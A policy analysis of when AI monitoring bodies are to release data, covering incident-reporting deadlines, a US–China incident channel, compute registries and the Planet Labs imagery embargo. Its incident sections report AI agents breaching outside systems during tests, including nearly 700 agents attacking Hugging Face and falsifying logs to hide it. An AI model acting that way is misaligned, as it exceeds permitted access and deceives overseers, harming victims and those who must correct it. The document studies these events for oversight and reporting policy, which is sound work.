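A warning doesn't need much detail, but it has to describe the weakness. Suppose a developer sent out this notice: "Agents under test have reached the internet through a server meant only for software downloads. Check whether yours can." It leaves out the company, the model, the victim and the date, yet every other developer could check its own servers the same afternoon. If the developer announced only that a serious incident had taken place, the same details would stay secret, but nobody could act on the news.

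Statistics need larger numbers, which take time to collect. Suppose a country counts four incidents in one year and eight in the next. If incidents occur independently and their underlying rate has not changed, there is about a 19% chance that at least eight of the 12 fall in the second year. The doubling would be weak evidence that AI systems had become more dangerous. A rise from 40 to 80 would almost never happen by chance alone.

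### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. The table compares those deadlines with the ones in two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and in the International Health Regulations, which cover disease outbreaks.

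| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm | 15 days | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
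| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York State |
| International Health Regulations | Possible international health emergency | 24 hours | World Health Organization (WHO) |

None of these deadlines runs from the incident itself. The EU code counts from when a company learns that its model was involved. SB 53 as enacted counts the 15 days from the discovery of the incident, although an analysis by the California State Assembly describes them as running from the incident.

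New York's version changed during negotiations. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes wording under which the 72 hours begin once a company has determined that an incident occurred, a decision the company could put off. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the agreed law also covers cases where the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which makes delay harder. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

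The definitions of a reportable incident matter as much as the deadlines. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So the law may not cover an agent that breaks into a company's servers but injures nobody. New York's law largely follows California's wording and may have the same gap. The EU code covers such a break-in better because it lists cybersecurity breaches separately.

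The EU and state rules also don't require anyone to warn countries outside the EU. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, according to the law's text on CounselStack. The same law exempts the reports from public records requests.

The health regulations do require governments to report across borders. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event by answering four questions: is it serious, is it unusual, is there a risk that it will spread abroad, and is there a risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Case counts and laboratory results can follow.

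Unless the reporting government agrees, WHO generally does not share a report with other governments until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed spread across borders. An AI body that copied only the 24-hour reporting deadline could still leave other countries waiting.

### Noticing and telling in the 2026 incidents

The age of an incident report has two parts:

age of report = time to notice the incident + time to tell others

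Deadlines that start at discovery limit only the time to tell. Three cases from 2026 show why the time to notice also matters.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. False logs delay detection, which a reporting deadline cannot prevent.

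The victim told the public before the developer knew it had anything to report. A law that applied only to developers would have produced no warning until at least a week after the attack ended. Under the EU code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI would have had until 25 July. An international system should therefore also accept reports from victims, even if they don't know whose model attacked them.

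In an earlier incident, an OpenAI agent gained access on 18 June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days later. If OpenAI noticed the access in June, it took far too long to report it. If it noticed on 8 September, its report two days later would have met even a 72-hour deadline, but the weakness in the portal could have been open for all 84 days.

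Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The earliest of these tests took place in April, so the disclosure came 91 to 120 days later.

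Developers would notice incidents sooner if they had a duty to look for them. A rule could, for example, give them seven days to review each outside connection their agents make. With another 72 hours allowed for reporting, Australia would have heard about the breach by 28 June at the latest, provided that the review uncovered it. This would take more work than a reporting deadline alone, because a person or program would have to read the logs of every test. The logs would also have to be protected from the agents.

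### Who could still have acted?

The next table shows the latest date a report would have been due under each rule if the developer had noticed the incident on the day it happened. It counts from the end of the attack on Hugging Face and dates the earliest Anthropic test to 30 April, the latest possible date.

| Incident | 72-hour rule | 15-day rule | 90-day embargo | First known report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
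| Anthropic's earliest test, by 30 April | 3 May | 15 May | 29 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | 21 June | 3 July | 16 September | 10 September |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 16 July | 28 July | 11 October | 16 July |

A report that met the 72-hour deadline could still have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted only about three days. A warning would have had to arrive within hours to interrupt it. Other platforms could still have used a report that arrived after 72 hours to search their own systems for the same intruders and fix the same weaknesses.

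Australian officials would have gained the most from fast reporting of the Medicare incident. With a report within 72 hours, they could have closed the portal, checked which records the agent had reached and looked for other intruders. A report after 15 days would have allowed the same steps, but anyone else who had found the weakness would have had almost two more weeks to use it. The malicious package is similar, since each day without a report gave more people a chance to install it.

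The earlier incidents could also have served as warnings about the later one. A report on the Medicare portal would have come 20 days before the attack on Hugging Face under the 72-hour rule, or eight days before it under the 15-day rule. A report on Anthropic's earliest test under the 15-day rule would have come eight weeks before the attack. Either report might have prompted OpenAI to check whether agents in its own tests could reach outside systems, although we can't know whether OpenAI would have found the problem in time.

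A 90-day embargo would have held back both warnings until after the July attack. The actual disclosures came at about the time such an embargo would have ended. By then, governments could investigate, compensate victims and look for similar weaknesses, but it was too late to prevent the attack.

### What California's yearly report can show

California's Office of Emergency Services will also publish a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. If the three 2026 cases had qualified as critical safety incidents and this were the only report on them, nobody could have acted before the new year, when the Medicare incident would have been 197 days old.

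Later reports can contain even older incidents. Suppose a company discovers an incident on 18 December 2026, the day it happens, and reports it 15 days later, on 2 January 2027. That is too late for the first report. If the incident appears in the second, on 1 January 2028, it will be 379 days old. It could miss that report too if officials haven't finished reviewing it, because each report covers the incidents they have reviewed since the last one.

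According to CalMatters (2025), the report may clarify how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but it will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which models pose the threat. A hospital that uses one of those models couldn't tell from the report whether to switch it off. Legislators could still use the totals to decide whether the law needs to change.

Incidents are also hard to anonymise when there are few of them. Suppose the office receives eight reports: three about stolen models, two about deception, two about cyberattacks and one about a death. Under the minimum-count rule described earlier, it could publish a separate count only for stolen models, and only if the three reports came from different companies. It would have to combine the rest. If it instead described one attack by nearly 700 agents, most readers would recognise the attack on Hugging Face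 even without any names.

The office could publish more if it described the weaknesses instead of the companies. It could report, for example, that agents in three incidents used passwords that staff had left in test files. Every developer could then check its own test files. Even if the report came out a year late, it could help companies that still had the problem.

### Reasons to wait

Publishing an incident report immediately can do harm. If a weakness has not been fixed, attackers can use the report to find it. Claims made before an investigation is finished may be wrong, and a government that blamed a rival state for an accident could start a crisis. Companies and governments may also stop looking for incidents if each discovery leads to lawsuits or sanctions.

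The health regulations illustrate this last problem. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travel from southern Africa. A government that saw this might hesitate before reporting the next variant. An AI agreement could reduce the problem by promising lighter penalties to those who report promptly. Berman and Oberfield describe a smaller step in New York, where a company that reports can distinguish what it controlled from what third parties controlled.

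Computer security partly addresses the problem of open weaknesses through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a weakness tells the product's maker privately, sets a deadline for a fix, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for such weaknesses, normally gives makers 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the weakness.

The 90-day delay applies only to publication, and the maker hears about the weakness immediately. Withholding the report from everyone would defeat the purpose, because the people who could fix the weakness would also have to wait. Under coordinated disclosure, the Australian government would have been the first to hear about a weakness in its own portal. The shorter limit also seems to fit the 2026 incidents better, because agents had already broken in.

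In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial that also gives the public a coarse warning. About a week after it reports a flaw to the maker, it publishes the names of the maker and the product, the date of its report and the date the 90 days end, but no technical details. Users then know that a fix is coming and can prepare to install it, while attackers learn little about how to break in.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product, and more information within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The authority that receives the warning normally passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries, but it can delay doing so for as long as security strictly requires.

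Staged reporting also addresses much of the concern about investigations. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. A first report can describe what happened and how to guard against it, and a later report can cover who was responsible.

Coordinated disclosure suits AI incidents less well than software weaknesses, for two reasons. First, makers can usually fix a software weakness with an update, but AI developers may have no quick way to fix a model's tendency to break out of tests. Without one, they would have to strengthen the barriers around the model or stop using it. Second, the recipient may be a rival government, which could use details of an unfixed weakness to attack the sender. A warning between rival states should therefore explain how to protect a system but not how to break into it.

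### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China, the world's two leading AI powers, have agreed to warn each other of AI incidents but have published almost nothing about how they will do it. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The next day, the Chinese government confirmed a channel for "AI incidents" in a statement quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither announcement defined an incident. InfoCom pointed out that the White House also did not say when the channel would start or what information the two sides would share.

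US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

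Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's account of the meeting, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), covers human control of military decisions but doesn't mention the channel. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that even the military understanding was not included in any written statement. The two governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

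Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that without agencies to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

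Suppose a company has 72 hours to report an incident to its government. If the government then has 48 hours to assess it and 24 hours to notify the other government, as in the health regulations, the warning could arrive six days after the company discovers the incident. With California's 15-day deadline for companies, it could take 18 days. The attack on Hugging Face was over in three days, so a channel meant to help stop such an attack would need to let companies alert both governments directly.

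The threshold could also rule out most of the 2026 incidents. Triolo expects one trigger to be an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's test, but perhaps not Chan's. The Medicare incident might meet neither, and Australia is not part of the channel anyway. Countries outside a bilateral channel depend on the developer or its government choosing to inform them.

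Triolo also thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Each side has reason to worry about what the other would do with a report. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials might expect Washington to treat a detailed report as grounds for more restrictions. They would risk less by sending a short warning that named the weakness but not the company or the model.

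## Which release schedule fits each kind of data?

A warning that names a weakness but not a company is coarse but goes out quickly. An inspector's chip register has to be both exact and prompt, while a yearly total for the public can be coarse and late. To choose a schedule, a monitoring body can ask four questions about each kind of data. What action should the data support? How old can they be before that action is no longer possible? What is the smallest change the recipient has to see? How long would the data remain useful to a rival?

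### When a public schedule exists

Suppose a figure stays sensitive for H days and is useful until it is A days old, and each report covers P days. To protect the owner, the body has to wait until even the newest entry in the report is H days old. The oldest entry is then H + P days old. A delay can satisfy both sides only if

H + P ≤ A

For example, a site's electricity use might be sensitive for 180 days, while energy planners can work with figures up to two years old. If the body holds a yearly report back for 180 days, the entries are between 180 and 545 days old at release, which suits both the owner and the planners.

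Data on training runs can never pass this test. The start date is sensitive until the developer launches the model, which happens after the run ends, but anyone who wants to stop the run has to learn of it before it ends. H is therefore greater than A however long the run takes. In the earlier example of a 289-day run, governments needed 44 days to analyse the data and respond, so the data could be at most 245 days old (A). If the developer launches the model 60 days after the run ends, the start date stays sensitive for 349 days (H).

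If delay fails, the body can try coarsening. The coarse figure has to show the smallest change that matters without revealing much that rivals don't already know. A country total of 1,000,000 chips, rounded to the nearest 50,000, can be off by 25,000. That many H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in just over a day, so the body can't use the rounded total to find a hidden cluster. The number of training runs is even harder to coarsen. Rounding it to the nearest five can hide a forbidden run, but releasing the exact number lets rivals see when a new run has begun.

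When neither delay nor coarsening works, only the verifier can hold adequate data. The body can still publish some data, but for a less time-sensitive purpose, such as tracking the growth of computing capacity.

### An illustrative schedule

The answers below are illustrative. They assume that a violator starts building a site 540 days before a 29-day run and receives the chips 90 days before the run, and that governments again need 44 days to respond.

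| Data | Action | Latest useful date | Smallest change that matters | How long the data stay sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Find missing chips | 75 days after delivery | 17 chips in one place | Exact counts: about a year. Locations: as long as the site is in use |
| Site capacity | Find undeclared sites | 525 days after construction starts | A site crossing a treaty limit | As long as the site is in use, unless outsiders can see it |
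| Declared training runs | Approve or forbid a run | Before the run starts | One run | Start date: until launch. Size: longer |
| Power readings | Catch undeclared training at a known site | The same day | A rhythm of about a second | Weeks or months |
| Incidents | Fix the same weakness elsewhere | Before the next attack | One incident | Until somebody fixes the weakness |

These answers lead to the following schedule, which is also only an illustration. No government or researcher has proposed it.

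| Data | Verifier | Member states | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Serial numbers and locations, monthly, after 1 day | Exact national totals and missing chips, quarterly, after 30 days | Regional totals to the nearest 5%, quarterly, after 60 days |
| Site capacity | Address and exact power, before construction | All sites, with size bands, quarterly, after 30 days | Sites above 10 MW, with size bands, half-yearly, after 90 days |
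| Declared training runs | Full notice before the start | World count of runs and inspections, quarterly, after 30 days | Size to within a factor of ten, at launch or two years after the run |
| Power readings | Results of tests at the site, the same day | Alarms in each country and their outcome, quarterly, after 30 days | Energy use of each large site to the nearest 10%, yearly, after 180 days |
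| Incidents | Full report within 24 hours of discovery | Warning about the weakness, the same day | The same warning after a fix, or after 90 days at most |

*Chip stocks.* Inspectors need serial numbers because no total is accurate enough to reveal 17 missing chips. With monthly reports, their data are at most 31 days old, well within the 75 days. Member states need exact totals to compare with their own trade records and intelligence. Their figures can be four months old, too late to stop the first run on new chips but early enough to demand an inspection. The public can follow growth from rounded totals, because a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year grows by about 26% each quarter. Regional totals are more likely than national ones to cover enough owners to hide each company's share, and rivals learn little from them after 60 days, since Epoch AI can publish estimates after about five weeks.

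*Site capacity.* A verifier that has the plans before construction can inspect the building while it is still empty. Member states get a list of every site so that they can check it against their own intelligence, but they don't need the exact power of a rival's data centre. The public list includes only sites above 10 MW because satellites can already find most of them. Researchers can compare the list with satellite images and report any large site that is missing. The list is at most about 273 days old, which leaves them 252 days to find such a site before the 525 days are over.

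*Declared training runs.* The verifier has to see the notice before the run starts because it may have to forbid the run. The same notice would reveal a developer's launch plans to other governments, so they get only a count, which shows them whether inspectors are checking the runs. The public gets the size after launch, when the start date no longer matters, as a tenfold range that hides how efficient the developer's methods are. The two-year limit covers developers that use a model internally and never launch it.

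*Power readings.* The verifier needs test results the same day because a large cluster can finish a forbidden run within hours. It needs the readings themselves only if a test raises an alarm. Member states can judge whether the system works from the number of alarms and what inspectors found. Yearly energy figures let the public study electricity demand, and after 180 days rivals can't use them to learn which chips are idle. The body should give the site's power capacity only as a range, because a reader with exact figures for both capacity and energy could calculate how busy the site had been.

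*Incidents.* The verifier needs the full report to find out what happened, but other governments need only a description of the weakness to protect their systems. The public version has to wait for a fix because attackers will read it too. If attackers already know the weakness, the body could shorten the 90 days to seven, as Google's Project Zero does.

The column for member states applies only if they trust the inspectorate to judge compliance. If each state judged compliance for itself, as under the test ban treaty, every state would need the same data as the verifier.

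### Publishing a coarse figure first

A monitoring body can release coarse data immediately and the details later. This works when recipients can act on the coarse data alone, as with an incident warning. But inspectors who learn only that a country has gained 100,000 chips don't know which site to visit, and a training run may be over by the time they get the list of sites.

Releasing data quickly can also undo the protection of a size band. Suppose the body updates its bands daily, and on 3 May a site moves from "10,000–50,000 chips" to "over 50,000". If the chips arrive in batches of 2,000, every reader knows the site's size to within 2,000 chips. With quarterly updates, the same move would reveal much less, because the site could have crossed the boundary at any time in the quarter and grown substantially since. The body should therefore decide the detail of the first figure and the speed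 of its release together.

### Testing fine data and releasing the result

The body can also run its tests on exact data and release only the outcome. For power readings this is nearly unavoidable, because averaging removes the rhythm that the test is meant to detect. A computer at the site could test the high-frequency readings, send the verifier an alarm or an all-clear, and pass on hourly averages.

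The recipients then have to trust the test, because they can't check whether someone has tampered with it. If researchers later invent a better test, nobody can apply it to readings the site has deleted. Keeping the readings would take little storage. Two a second add up to about 63 million a year, or roughly 250 megabytes at four bytes each. The site could keep them in a sealed device that opens only when both the operator and the verifier agree, though an operator with something to hide might refuse to open it.

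Even yes-or-no answers leak information if someone can choose the questions. A rival who could ask whether a site had more than 500,000 chips, then more than 250,000 or 750,000, and so on, could work out the exact count, up to a million, in 20 questions. The body therefore has to fix the tests in advance and limit how often it runs them. An alarm may also reveal a lawful secret, such as the fact that a developer has begun a permitted training run.

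### Letting an alarm end an embargo

An agreement can specify that an alarm ends an embargo. For instance, if the number of missing chips in a country exceeded the alarm level, other member states would receive that country's site register within 24 hours instead of waiting for the next quarterly report.

False alarms would expose honest parties' data early. With quarterly tests and a 5% false-alarm rate, a country that never broke the rules would have a 19% chance of losing its embargo at least once in a given year. At a 1% rate, the chance would be 4%. The agreement could require a second, independent test to confirm the first before the data go out. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, both would give false alarms together only 0.25% of the time, which would lower the yearly chance to about 1%. But if each caught 95% of violations, the two together would catch only 90%. The tests may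 also not be independent, since a late customs record could distort both.

If the parties have to agree that an alarm is genuine before data is released, the accused state can argue until the run is over. Automatic release avoids this delay, but it gives rivals a reason to provoke alarms, for example by misreporting their own exports. A sensible compromise would give inspectors immediate access after the first alarm and other governments the data only after an inspection or a fixed number of days, whichever came first.

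### Sealing data with a digital fingerprint

An embargo gives a party time to alter its records. A digital fingerprint can reveal such changes. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a hash function computes from a file of any length, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The party publishes the string at once and the file later. Anyone can then run the function on the file and check that the strings match.

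Small files need extra protection. If a file contained only a chip count below one million, a rival could discover the count within seconds by calculating the fingerprint of every possible count and seeing which one matched. The party therefore adds a long random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint and keeps that number secret until the release.

A party can also fingerprint each entry separately and combine the results into one published string. It can later open a single entry and prove that it belonged to the original register. In the earlier example of a country with 5 million chips, inspectors could pick 91 entries at random, and the country would have to open only those. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar method for nuclear declarations in 2019. Under their proposal, a state would commit to a complete list of its sites at the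 start but reveal the sites in stages, as inspections and negotiations progressed.

A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the file. A file that was false from the start will still match, so inspectors have to compare opened entries with real chips. A party might also refuse to open an entry or claim to have lost the random number. The agreement would have to treat either as a violation, because otherwise a party could use them to avoid being checked. If a party published a fingerprint each time it started a training run, rivals could count its runs. It could prevent this by publishing one every week, whether or not it had anything to declare.

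### Expiry dates and the Planet Labs case

Under automatic expiry, the body sets a release date for each record when it collects it, and the record comes out then unless somebody formally extends the embargo. This suits information that becomes less sensitive over time, such as launch plans, but not the location of a small data centre. An extension can itself be revealing, because if 59 of 60 records come out on time, readers will wonder why the other one was held back.

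The larger danger is that those in charge will keep extending the embargo. Planet Labs, a Californian company, photographs most of the world's land once a day with more than 200 satellites and normally delivers the images to customers within hours. After the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, the company lengthened that delay three times in a month.

| Date in 2026 | Delay | Area |
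|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 96 hours | Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, without Iran |
| 10 March | 14 days | Iran and nearby allied bases added |
| 4 April | Indefinite, backdated to 9 March | Iran, the Gulf states and other conflict zones in the region |

Planet limited its images in March to stop adversaries from endangering allied and NATO personnel and civilians, according to AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). It chose the 14-day delay after consulting experts inside and outside government, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026). At that time, Planet and its competitor Vantor said that no government had ordered the limits, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite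 image providers to withhold images indefinitely. Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

The Wire (2026) quotes the April email, which made the change retroactive to 9 March. Images taken between 9 and 21 March would have been due by 4 April under the 14-day rule, but the new policy covered them too. Customers who had planned around the two-week delay found that it gave them no right to the images. Planet promised to release some of them case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. It gave no end date for the rest, so they could be withheld for as long as somebody judged that the reason for withholding them still applied. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) quotes the company as withholding images "until the conflict ends", while BBC's *Concerns after satellite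 provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* has "until the security risk has abated".

The security concern had some basis. The Space Review reports that Iran used commercial images, some bought by China, to target US bases. But *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), found no evidence that any of the images came from a US company. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay was enough to solve the targeting problem, and he suspected that embarrassing revelations were the reason for the indefinite delay. His argument is convincing for ships and mobile launchers, which will have moved after two weeks, but weaker for a damaged radar station, because an attacker might still want to know whether to strike it again.

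### What journalists and analysts lost

Journalists had used promptly released images to investigate a missile strike that killed about 175 people, most of them children, at a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February. They concluded an American missile was probably responsible, which President Trump denied. A US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to news reports cited in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). In the same article, Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat said the two-week delay mainly reduced certainty, because without recent images his team had to qualify its early findings more carefully.

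Benjamin Strick, an independent investigator, told CJR that the critical period is the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. By that standard, even the original 96-hour delay was too long. If images stay dangerous for 14 days and fact-checkers need them within three, no public schedule can both avoid the danger and serve fact-checkers. A historian or war crimes investigator could have worked with the 14-day delay, but not with the indefinite one.

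Delayed images also affected the monitoring of an agreement. RBC-Ukraine, citing CNN, reports that images from June and July, which had been withheld at the US government's request, appeared to show Iran repairing sites where it may have stored enriched uranium. Some of the work took place while a memorandum Iran had signed with the United States in late June was still in force, which raised the question of whether Iran had broken it. Independent analysts needed Planet's images to ask that question, although the US government could rely on its own satellites.

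### What they used instead

Many turned to Copernicus, the EU's free satellite programme, whose images are less detailed. Others bought images from the European company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. Bellingcat used Copernicus radar data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf.

The *Washington Post* relied on pictures released by Iran. According to Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, *Post* reporters located 128 images from Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Copernicus images. They found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. CJR reports that older Planet images showed ten damaged or destroyed structures missing from Iran's pictures. The embargo failed to keep the damage secret and left reporters dependent on what Iran chose to show.

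Copernicus images then began to arrive later as well. In October, Bellingcat compared when Copernicus satellites took images with when the public could download them. It found an extra delay of about 24 hours for Gaza, Israel and some nearby areas, beginning on 28 March, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). The European Commission confirmed on 5 November that restrictions existed but gave neither a full list of areas nor an end date. Geoawesome argues that a 24-hour delay makes the images less useful for following fast events but still valuable for later analysis. Bellingcat could detect the delay because it knew both times for each image. An AI monitoring body should likewise put the event date and release date on every record, so that outsiders can see when an embargo gets longer.

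### How much Planet has restored

In early July, Planet restored access to about 250,000 images of some 800 sites in Iran. The oldest had been withheld for about 116 days. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) describes the limits as lifted across the Middle East, but a BBC report republished by Cedar News quotes Planet as saying that delays remained in other parts of the region, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza.

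On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il reported, citing the *New York Times*, that companies were still restricting access to satellite imagery at the US government's request. A *New York Times* report from November, summarised in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), found limits across large parts of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces are not officially stationed. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

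US law already has a safeguard that might have prevented this. The government can order satellite companies to withhold images, but since 2020 such limits must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary", as CJR explains. The government has never formally used this power. It made a request instead, and the companies, which depend heavily on government contracts, complied. An expiry rule for AI data would therefore have to cover voluntary delays as well as formal ones. It would also help if a second institution held a copy of the data and had a duty to release it on the agreed date, because Planet's customers had nobody else to ask.

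### What AI proposals say about publication

The proposals for an AI monitoring body cover data collection in much more detail than data release. If the yearly report from CFG's proposed compute registry came out 90 days after the year ended, its oldest figures would be 455 days old. At Epoch AI's growth rates, the world's stock of compute would have grown three- to fourfold in that time. The report could still show the general trend, because its growth projection would help readers correct for the delay.

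CFG also wants the body to make public who controls computing power and who has access to it, but the world total in the yearly report wouldn't show either. The body would also study how computing resources are divided among industries, populations and regions. CFG doesn't specify whether those results would be public, and some would be hard to publish safely because a table by region and industry could easily have cells with only one or two owners.

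The proposal contains no rules on confidentiality, rounding or minimum numbers of owners, and no deadline for the yearly report. It also doesn't specify which registry entries member states could see. Scher and colleagues are more specific about recipients, but their draft promises unfiltered data only to the United States and China, so the other members would still have to negotiate what they receive and when. The Planet case also makes it hard to ignore that CFG's report doesn't establish whether the registry could agree to a government's request to hold back an embarrassing figure, or for how long.
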